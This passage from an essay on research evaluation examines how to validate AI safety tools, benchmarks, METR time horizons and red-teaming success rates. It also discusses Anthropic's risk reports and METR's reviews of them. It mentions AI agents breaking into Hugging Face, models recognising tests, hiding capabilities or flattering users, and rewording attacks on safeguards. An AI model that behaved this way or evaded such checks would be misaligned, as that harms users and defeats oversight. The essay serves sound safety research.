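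Practical tasks may also undervalue tools that help people notice things. In the probing study, an autoencoder feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar led researchers to discover that a well-known dataset labelled many ungrammatical sentences as correct. They later found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same errors and counted this against autoencoders, but by then they knew what to look for. A fairer test would give two groups of people the same dataset, one with an autoencoder and one with ordinary probes, and see which group finds more errors.

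*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) continues the argument for hypotheses, saying that people can use an explanation to fix a model only if the explanation could turn out to be wrong. It asks for a component that stays the same from one test to the next, a predictable effect when someone changes that component, and a clear standard of success. These demands are sensible for a paper that claims to have found the cause of a fault. A paper that offers a tool for finding such causes can meet them by testing the tool on planted faults, before anyone has used it on a real one.

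### A worked review

Suppose that a reviewer receives the Lantern paper. It says that Lantern put the planted components in its top ten in 47 of 50 small models, each with 200 components, and "outperforms existing tools". It also has an attractive diagram of the ten components that Lantern ranked highest when an ordinary language model flattered a user. The paper has no hypothesis. The reviewer doesn't mention this, and asks for four checks instead. The team comes back with these invented results:

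| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Ground-truth validation: an outsider plants mechanisms in 40 new models and makes half of them unusually quiet | Lantern finds 19 of the 20 active ones and 14 of the 20 quiet ones |
| Random control: run Lantern on scrambled copies of the ordinary model, which also has 200 components | On average, 1 of the top ten components is the same as before |
| Simple baselines: rank components by activity, or switch off each one in turn | Activity finds 18 active and 1 quiet. Switching off finds 20 active and 17 quiet, but takes 200 runs to Lantern's one |
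| Held-out use: switch off Lantern's top ten and try new prompts that contain false statements | The model agrees 31% of the time, down from 40%. With ten random components off, it agrees 39% of the time. With a prompt telling it not to flatter, 22% |

The results on the new models show that Lantern isn't just detecting activity, which the results on the original 50 couldn't rule out. Finding 14 of 20 is a good result, since a random ranking would find about 1 in 20. But the paper should say that Lantern misses quiet mechanisms more often.

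Lantern always lists ten components, even for a model that has learned nothing, so in the random control the reviewer should check whether the list differs from the trained model's. Two unrelated lists of ten out of 200 would share half a component on average (10 × 10 ÷ 200), so an overlap of one is little cause for concern. An overlap of eight would mean that Lantern was mostly responding to how the model is built, much as some saliency maps responded to edges in the image.

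One baseline, switching off components one at a time, is slightly more accurate than Lantern, so the paper should drop the claim that Lantern "outperforms existing tools". But Lantern comes close to that accuracy with a single run, which would matter a great deal in a model with 100,000 components. The team should claim that Lantern is faster, and say that it hasn't yet been tested on a model of that size.

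In the held-out test, switching off Lantern's components clearly reduced flattery more than switching off random ones did. If it had made no difference, that wouldn't have proved Lantern wrong, since other components might have taken over. The prompt reduced flattery more than Lantern did, so the team can't present Lantern as the best way to stop flattery. It can still say that Lantern helps locate where flattery happens, which a prompt can't do. The reviewer should also check that the model answers neutral questions as well as before, because a model that has stopped making sense will also agree with fewer false statements.

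If a conference allows five days for a response, the team could probably run the random control and the activity ranking, but might not be able to get 40 new models from an outsider. The reviewer could then accept a narrower claim, that Lantern finds active mechanisms in small models, and leave the rest for a later paper. None of the four checks explains why models flatter people. The reviewer might suggest that question as the next project, but shouldn't lower this paper's score for leaving it unanswered.

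## Evaluation tools and red-teaming: what results can show

The Lantern team could test its tool on mechanisms that an outsider had planted. Researchers measuring how well a model reasons can't plant a known amount of reasoning in it, so they have to argue that their test measures reasoning. Whether a reviewer should expect that argument depends on what the paper offers.

### Software, tests and findings

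An evaluation paper may offer software that runs tests, a test that produces a score, or a finding about a model. Many papers offer more than one, and a reviewer can easily judge the software by a standard that only makes sense for the finding.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework for running tests on language models. Each test combines three components. A dataset contains questions with target answers or grading instructions. A solver gets an answer from the model, either by asking directly or by having it reason step by step and criticize its own draft. A scorer compares the final answer with the target, and may be a language model.

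The documentation includes a small example based on the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person can work out that someone else has a false belief. Neither of the two sample questions shown requires this. One asks where some boots were at the beginning of a story, and the other asks where Hannah will look for a sweater that she moved herself. A model could answer both correctly just by keeping track of the objects. They may be control questions, which a good test would mix with harder ones.

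Inspect, an evaluation framework, runs good and poor sets of questions in the same way, so a weakness in the questions isn't a fault in the framework. Its developers need to make engineering claims, for instance that it works with models from different companies and keeps a full log of each run. They don't need to make an evaluative claim, because the framework provides no evidence about any model until someone adds a test. The evaluations track at NeurIPS asks all its authors which claims their work supports, but the developers of a framework can answer only in general terms.

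Software and tests are harder to separate in practice. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and each of those needs a claim about what its score means. A framework's default settings can also affect results. For example, a default that cut off long answers without warning would make every model that writes at length seem worse. A reviewer could ask the developers to rerun a few well-known tests and see whether they get the published scores.

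A test needs a claim about what its score shows, because people will read the score as a statement about the model. A finding based on the test depends on that claim being true, but also needs its own evidence. For example, "Model A repairs more faulty programs than model B" could be wrong even on an excellent test if the researchers tried only 20 programs or gave model A more time.

### Construct validity

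Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They check whether a test covers all the important parts of the property and predicts what people do outside the test. They also check whether its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same property, and whether they agree less with scores on tests of other properties. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the last two checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

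*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They answered 21 questions about each, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's claims.

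| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Bean and colleagues considered 47.8% of the benchmarks' definitions contested. This was a particular problem for alignment benchmarks, which tried to measure properties such as "harmlessness". Benchmark authors also often chose questions because they were easy to get. About 12% of benchmarks relied entirely on readily available material, and another 27% did so in part. This can distort a test in ways its makers don't notice. For example, people who write a mathematics exam for students without calculators pick numbers that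 are easy to work with, so a model's score on that exam won't predict how well it does with harder numbers.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, and conclude that it is generally a valid test of that subject. But models did significantly worse on new problems of the same type, probably because some of the original ones were in their training data. They also think researchers should be more careful about treating a GSM8K score as evidence of logical reasoning in general, a broader claim that the score may not support.

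Few papers would do well on all of so many questions, so the review's finding that nearly every paper had at least one weakness is less damning than it sounds. Most papers also had only one main reader. When two people read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

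Conferences had accepted all 445 papers, so their reviewers evidently didn't insist on evidence of validity or on statistics. Requiring a hypothesis would have done little to change this, since the makers of a reasoning benchmark could correctly predict that larger models will score higher and still be measuring memorized answers. If reviewers had asked what a high score is evidence for, and how the authors know, they would have found that almost half of the papers had no evidence of validity.

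Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark authors. Its items include keeping some questions secret, studying the mistakes models make, and separately testing any skill that the benchmark requires but isn't about, such as following a strict answer format. They don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, and suggest that authors explain the ones they skip. SIGSOFT's standards in software engineering work similarly.

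### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced one of the best-known measures in AI without a conventional hypothesis. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted to express what models can do in terms of human work, so the paper proposes the "time horizon" and tries it out on 170 tasks. Under the ecologists' definition, the paper has no hypothesis because it offers a new quantity and a way to calculate it, not a cause.

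METR first finds out how long each task takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates. The model then attempts each task six times. Human reviewers check runs in which the model may have cheated the scoring system, and change the score if necessary.

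METR next fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time t:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b × ln t))

The number a is higher for a model that does better overall, and b measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when a = b × ln t, so the 50% time horizon is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

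The hours in a 16-hour horizon describe how hard a task is, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. A model with that horizon also doesn't necessarily have an even chance of success on every 16-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

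The measure relies on the assumptions that the time a person needs is a good guide to how hard a task is for a model, and that METR's tasks resemble the work people care about. METR acknowledges the limits of the second assumption. Its tasks are self-contained and mostly about software, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The people it times have little background knowledge of the task, like a new employee or a freelancer, so an expert who already knew the project would probably be faster. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

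### What critics of the time horizon questioned

The critics mostly attack what METR's number measures. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He complains that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers and that the tasks are unrealistic, since few require a model to deal with other people or use a scarce resource carefully. He credits METR with itself listing how the tasks differ from real work, but thinks people who share the graph ignore those differences.

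*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models' horizons fell during 2025. Solving three more of these tasks would raise a model's success rate in that range by 21 percentage points. The task topics were also public, so a company could improve its result by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since people need software that works reliably. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate. It says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

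In November 2026 this dispute turned to how AI performs on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the figure rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam uses these estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. On METR's own tasks, by contrast, the best public models now have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours.

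The gap is large, but OpenAI's figures don't contradict METR's. OpenAI's tasks come from projects with a long history, a kind of work that METR warns its own tasks leave out. OpenAI also reports that success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing one kind of code. The figures do contradict the common reading of the graph, that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do about half of whatever a professional does in 27 hours. The success rate on OpenAI's tasks also doubled in seven months, so both measures show fast progress.

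### A measure that runs out of tasks

The time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. Estimating it requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, so it became harder as models improved. METR (2026) reported in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few such tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of a new model as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said she didn't take the specific number literally. In May, METR added a warning that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

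New tasks help, but they also change what is being measured. With the task set METR introduced in January, the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131. The new estimate was within the old one's margin of error, so the drop may not mean much. But METR acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and that replacing some of them slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. A new set can't be a fresh sample from a population of tasks that nobody has defined. Herrmann and colleagues made the same complaint about significance tests on benchmarks.

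METR published its next update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks answer some of the complaints about realism, but METR has to rely on human opinion to score them, which brings back the problem of whether the scorers are right.

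If a reviewer had insisted on a hypothesis in 2025, METR could easily have predicted that time horizons grow exponentially, and its data fit that pattern much better than a straight line. But that hypothesis wouldn't have answered Witkin or Naam, because a poor measure can grow exponentially too. It would have been more useful to ask how many tasks support the estimate at each length, and how well the score predicts success on work that METR didn't design.

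### What successes and failures prove in red-teaming

Construct validity matters less when researchers only want to know whether something can happen. One confirmed success by a program that rewords refused requests proves that the model has a weakness, even if the testers chose the request, wording and moment that suited them best. Such choices weaken the usability studies that Greenberg and Buxton criticized, but they do no harm in red-teaming, because a real attacker would also choose the best case.

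Failure is much weaker evidence. Suppose that the program makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate p could still be above zero, and the usual way to say how far above is to find the rate at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. That sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

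1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

A paper could truthfully report 300 failed attacks on a model that would probably fail within 100 attempts. When no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so testers need about 3,000 failed attacks to lower the bound to 0.1% and 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. A model with hundreds of millions of users could cause a lot of harm at either rate.

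These figures also assume that the attempts are independent. If the program rewords ten requests 30 times each, and the model either always or never complies with a particular request, the testers have run only ten independent tests, and their upper bound is 26%, not 1%. If the person or program judging the answers misses half of the successes, the bound for 300 independent attempts doubles to about 2%.

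However many attempts fail, the result doesn't cover methods that the testers didn't try. A 1% bound on the success rate applies only to attempts like theirs, and someone may invent a better technique next month. A red-teaming paper that reports no successes therefore needs an evaluative claim more than a paper that reports a success does. Its authors have to say which attackers, requests and numbers of attempts the result is supposed to cover.

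### Why attack success rates often can't be compared

Many papers use attack success rates to argue that one technique is better than another, or that one model is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these comparisons often have no sound basis. Their criticism does not cover red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour.

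One red-teaming technique can have a higher success rate than another just because it had more attempts. Comparing the two rates is then like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. In one published comparison, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own technique and 31% for a rival, but theirs had 392 responses to each harmful request and the rival had one. If every response had a 1% chance of being harmful, and one harmful response counted as success, a technique with one response would succeed on 1% of requests and a technique with 392 would succeed on 98% (1 − 0.99^392).

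The term "attack success rate" can mislead, because it usually means the share of requests on which the attacker eventually succeeded, not the share of attempts. Two models can have the same rate for single attempts and very different rates for repeated ones. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the rest, while another complies with each of the 100 one time in five. With one attempt per request, both have a rate of about 20%. With 50 attempts per request, the first model stays at 20%, while the second rises to almost 100%.

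Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated part of the published study. Across most of the settings they tried, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20%, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts varied considerably. In another test they sent each request 50 times without disguising it, and the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 specialized techniques reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. But a new technique that gets 50 attempts should have to beat the plain request repeated 50 times, much as Lantern had to be compared with the simple method of switching off components one at a time.

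The requests themselves may not be harmful, in which case a model that answers them hasn't failed a safety test. The earlier study used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities, where the study had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

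Finally, the judge can make one model look worse than another. The rate that researchers should expect to report is:

reported rate = h × α + f × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, h is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both:

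| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge recognizes (h) | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attempts the judge counts as successes (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

One model can look much less safe than another only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. For example, researchers found that their judges often misread one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, as harmful, but rarely made that mistake on other models. Researchers can correct the result if they know, for each model, the share of harmful answers the judge flags (h) and the share of harmless answers it flags (f). The true rate of harmful answers is then α = (reported rate − f) ÷ (h − f). To find h and f, people need to check a sample of each model's answers by hand, and Chouldechova and colleagues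 say that red-teaming papers rarely report such checks.

Readers often can't tell how a paper calculated its rate, because the definition is ambiguous and the published code leaves out the calculation. Even the authors may be unable to recalculate the rate later if they saved only the totals. Software like Inspect directly affects the quality of findings because it logs every run by default.

What a reviewer should ask for depends on what the paper claims:

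| Claim | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| This model has a certain weakness | At least one success that a competent person has confirmed, the model's exact version, and the number of attempts it took |
| This weakness is rare | How the testers chose their attempts, how independent these were, and an upper bound on the rate |
| This technique beats another | The same requests, number of attempts and judge for both, and a comparison with plain requests repeated equally often |
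| This model is safer than another | All of the above where they apply, and the judge's error rates on each model |

None of these requests involves a hypothesis about why an attack on a model succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues mention hypothesis tests, but mainly to warn that a statistically significant difference between two rates means little if the rates measure different things.

### Is one demonstrated weakness enough?

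Reviewers could reasonably disagree about a paper that introduces a new red-teaming technique and shows that it works once, on one model. One view is that a single success is enough. If a company has said that its model won't help with a certain kind of crime, one confirmed counterexample disproves that claim, and the company can start work on a fix. Asking the authors to show that the technique works on ten other models would delay the warning and could be expensive, and small teams may not have access to the models.

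The opposing view is that other researchers learn very little from one more successful attack. Testers have found ways around the safeguards of many models, so few readers will be surprised that another one has a weakness. The company may change the model before the paper appears, and then nobody can repeat the result. The authors may also have adjusted their technique until it worked on that one model, in which case they have found a fault in the model but haven't shown that the technique works on others.

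Computer-security researchers have dealt with this problem for much longer. Their conferences regularly publish papers whose main contribution is to break something, without requiring a theory of why engineers make mistakes. But someone who finds an ordinary bug in a single product will usually report it to the manufacturer rather than write a conference paper. The attack papers that become well known tend to reveal a whole class of weakness. For example, Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, demonstrated a flaw on particular chips, but the paper mattered so much because nearly all modern processors share the design technique that caused the flaw.

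Security researchers usually state a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Chouldechova and colleagues want AI red-teamers to adopt a version that specifies what counts as success, which requests the result is meant to cover, and the conditions of the attack. Like a hypothesis, a threat model commits researchers to a definition of success and lets others check whether they met it, but it doesn't require them to predict that they will.

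The comparison with security is imperfect because a manufacturer can often fix a bug and confirm that it is gone, while a developer who trains a model to refuse one wording may leave it vulnerable to many others. A single demonstration is therefore more worrying in AI, because the weakness may survive the fix. It is also less informative, because nobody knows how far the weakness extends until someone tests more cases.

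The security researchers' practice still suggests a sensible rule. One confirmed weakness is enough for a paper about the model, or about a safeguard that was supposed to work, but if the paper is about the technique, the authors should say where they expect it to work and test it there. For the rewording program, they might claim that it succeeds on at least a quarter of refused requests, within 20 attempts each, on models from three companies that played no part in its development.

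## The evidence base of AI safety and the cost of review errors

Conference reviewers never see much of the evidence that people use to judge whether an AI system is safe, because companies and evaluators publish it themselves. An AI researcher whose tool a conference rejects can immediately post it online, whereas a biologist whom the NIH refused to fund often couldn't afford to do the work.

### Where safety evidence appears

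Some AI safety research is published in journals and at machine learning conferences. The rest appears in workshop papers, which usually get lighter review, in preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review), or on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

The largest companies also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, for example, cover whether agents get around explicit prohibitions, hide problems from users or take destructive actions, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR and other evaluators publish their findings on their own websites.

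There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for how much of this evidence has passed peer review. Any figure would depend on what counts as one piece of evidence, since a system card may describe dozens of experiments and a workshop paper only one. Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks can't provide one because it covered only conference papers.

Companies that publish their own evidence can also choose what to leave out. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a forum post, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the leading companies consistently report capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank. A conference reviewer could ask for the missing results and recommend rejection without them, but a reader of a system card cannot.

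Work without formal review can still get careful criticism, as sparse autoencoders did. But popular work gets most of this criticism, and sparse autoencoders got it after several teams had built on the method.

Requiring a hypothesis at conferences would therefore do little to stop people from adopting a tool. Engineers who want to use Inspect can install it without knowing what reviewers thought of it. The requirement would matter more to doctoral students and university researchers, who need publications to get jobs, and to officials and journalists who treat peer review as a sign of quality. It would probably most affect which tools academics build and how they describe them, while company staff could ignore it.

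### How AI safety differs from biology and software

AI researchers rarely have five years to study one model. Geneticists could spend that long collecting more DNA to find out whether a variant was linked to schizophrenia, because the human genome would barely change in the meantime. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came out in October and November, more than three months after the mid-July date of the models they covered. Tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

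This fast turnover is a reason to review tools quickly rather than ask authors to spend a year building a theory. It also makes a single validation less valuable, since Lantern's success on last year's models is weaker evidence about this year's. Reviewers could ask the team to publish its method for planting mechanisms so that others can repeat the test on each new generation of models.

Restricted access to models and data is the difference between AI safety and other sciences that most favours something like a hypothesis requirement. Outsiders can't rerun a tool if it works only on a private model or if the results depend on confidential data, so readers have to trust that the researchers didn't pick the best of many attempts. That makes it more useful for the researchers to fix their comparison in advance and lodge the plan with someone outside the company. But it would be unfair to demand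 tests on ten leading models from a small university team that can't get access to them.

AI developers also test their own products, as do inventors of biostatistical methods and interface toolkits, but an AI company may have billions of dollars at stake in the result. Reviewers should therefore put more weight on who ran a test. A plan registered in advance would help with selective reporting, because readers could see which planned tests a company had not reported, but the company could still choose easy tests.

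In AI, a test result may also directly affect a decision to release a product. A false finding about a gene wastes a lot of research money, but a drug based on it would still have to pass clinical trials. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, decisions about whether a model is ready and which safeguards it needs can depend on the quality of its tests. The company's example is a test that counts how often a model refuses to discuss suicide. A model that refused every time would get an excellent score but wouldn't help someone in a crisis. Its developers could have correctly predicted that score, so reviewers would need to question the measure itself.

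Nobody has observed the kind of AI catastrophe that risk reports are meant to rule out. Michiels and colleagues could check gene signatures against records of which patients had died. There is no such record for AI takeover, and researchers can't wait for one. No experiment could confirm in advance that a model won't cause a catastrophe, so it is unreasonable to demand a confirmatory test of that claim. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, for example by planting misbehaviour and seeing whether a monitoring system catches it.

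Smaller failures give researchers some opportunity to check safety tests against real behaviour. METR investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has compared how models treat warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, which surprised the researchers. But models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them. Nobody knows whether the same is true of rare and very harmful behaviour.

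### Different standards for different uses

Some of these differences favour stricter review and others looser review. How strict a reviewer should be depends largely on what happens if the reviewer is wrong, as a simple rule can illustrate.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a chance p that a tool is sound. If the reviewer accepts it and it is sound, the benefit is B. If the reviewer accepts it and it isn't sound, the harm is C. Rejection counts as zero. The reviewer should accept the tool when the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

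p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C)

Researchers might use a tool that flags a model's answers as possible lies to find answers worth investigating. If the tool works, they find faults they would otherwise have missed, and if it doesn't, they waste some time on false leads. With a benefit (B) of 9 in the first case and a loss (C) of 1 in the second, the tool is worth accepting if its chance of being sound is above 10%.

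Suppose a company wants to use the same tool to certify that a model is honest enough to release. If the tool is sound, the company gains a little confidence, but if it isn't, the company may release a model that deceives people. With a benefit B of 1 and a harm C of 9, the tool is worth using only if the chance that it is sound is above 90%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure B and C precisely for a real tool. But the example shows why it would be a mistake to set one standard of evidence for all safety tools, or even for all uses of one tool.

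The rule also gives a way to think about what a hypothesis is worth. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 30% chance that the lie detector is sound. That is enough for finding leads but not for certifying a model. The team then runs a check that 90% of sound tools would pass and only 20% of unsound ones. If the tool passes, the chance that it is sound rises to:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

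A second check of the same quality raises the chance to just under 90%, and a third raises it to about 97%. These figures assume the checks are independent. If all three used the same kind of planted lie, a tool that could detect only that kind would pass every time.

A sentence that begins "We hypothesize" changes the 30% chance that a tool is sound only if papers on sound tools are more likely to include one than papers on unsound tools. If every author can write such a sentence, the chance stays at 30%. A hypothesis that the team registered before a difficult test would raise the chance, but mostly because readers could then trust the test.

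Early adoption makes the reviewer's decision less important. If half of the potential users would adopt the tool whatever the reviewer decides, the decision affects only half of the benefit (B) and half of the harm (C), so the standard for acceptance, C ÷ (B + C), stays the same. But acceptance may change how people use the tool. Researchers who downloaded it as a preprint may have treated its output as a set of leads, while an official may take a conference's acceptance as approval to use the tool for certifying models. Reviewers could reduce this risk by asking authors to state which uses their evidence supports.

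The rule depends on the assumption that a sound tool is beneficial, but a red-teaming program that reliably defeats safeguards could help criminals because it works. That risk is a reason to warn the developer before publication, and perhaps to withhold some details, whether or not the paper states a hypothesis.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic faces the stricter standard in its risk reports because it uses them to argue that its models are safe enough. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers want). One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely".

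The risk report would easily satisfy a hypothesis requirement under a broad definition, because it states its claims clearly and numbers them. The evidence for them is harder to assess. Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" conclusion with four narrower claims, each worded more cautiously, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of moderate evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. A model that can recognize tests might undermine the evidence for more than one of the four claims. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

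In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

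That last point matters most for judging methods. If Anthropic would have reached the same reassuring conclusion about a more dangerous model, its tests resemble Lantern's easy test with 11 components, which a random tool would probably pass. How long the conclusion holds also depends on why the risk is low. If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, its safety is little evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

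Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reasoned well and still formed too favourable a view. Peer reviewers would be in the same position if a company withheld unfavourable examples from a paper it submitted.

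METR had more access for a second review, which covered the section on AI systems that automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

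Alongside the November review, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speedup could help other companies go faster and so increase the danger. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

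McCandlish may be right about the danger, but outside scientists can't verify the conclusion. Critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, and Mother Jones notes that companies decide how much access to give. For its November review, however, METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Such a disclosure doesn't replace the evidence, but readers can see from it which conclusions they have to take on trust. Reviewers could ask for the same disclosure in any tool paper that relies on private data.

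### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar problem when they decide whether to regulate AI. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

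Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments can also act to obtain better evidence. They argue that regulation should aim first to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they propose 15 goals of this kind, including incident reporting and independent risk assessments. They also warn that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. A high standard of evidence can prevent pointless rules, but it can also help companies keep people from finding out what their products do.

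Their reply applies to peer review as well. A new tool often provides evidence that nobody has yet. If reviewers rejected a lie detector because its inventors had no hypothesis about why models lie, they would make it harder for anyone to learn enough to form one. This argument supports accepting tools that look for problems, but not weak certification tools, which could leave people thinking a question is settled when hardly anyone has studied it.

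Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks outside evaluators should spend less effort checking companies' claims and more effort producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about risk and finding creative ways to test them.

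This is a good argument for hypotheses in AI safety investigations, but it doesn't apply to the tools that investigators use. An investigator with a hypothesis about hidden misbehaviour may need a lie detector, a monitoring system and a way to search thousands of records. Someone has to build these tools and find out how often they are wrong.

Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell which evaluators are competent. She admits that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident fell short of this. The report described the method but left out the prompts and code. A reviewer of a tool paper would want both, since small changes to a prompt can change how a language model classifies a record.

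### How well people and models judge safety research

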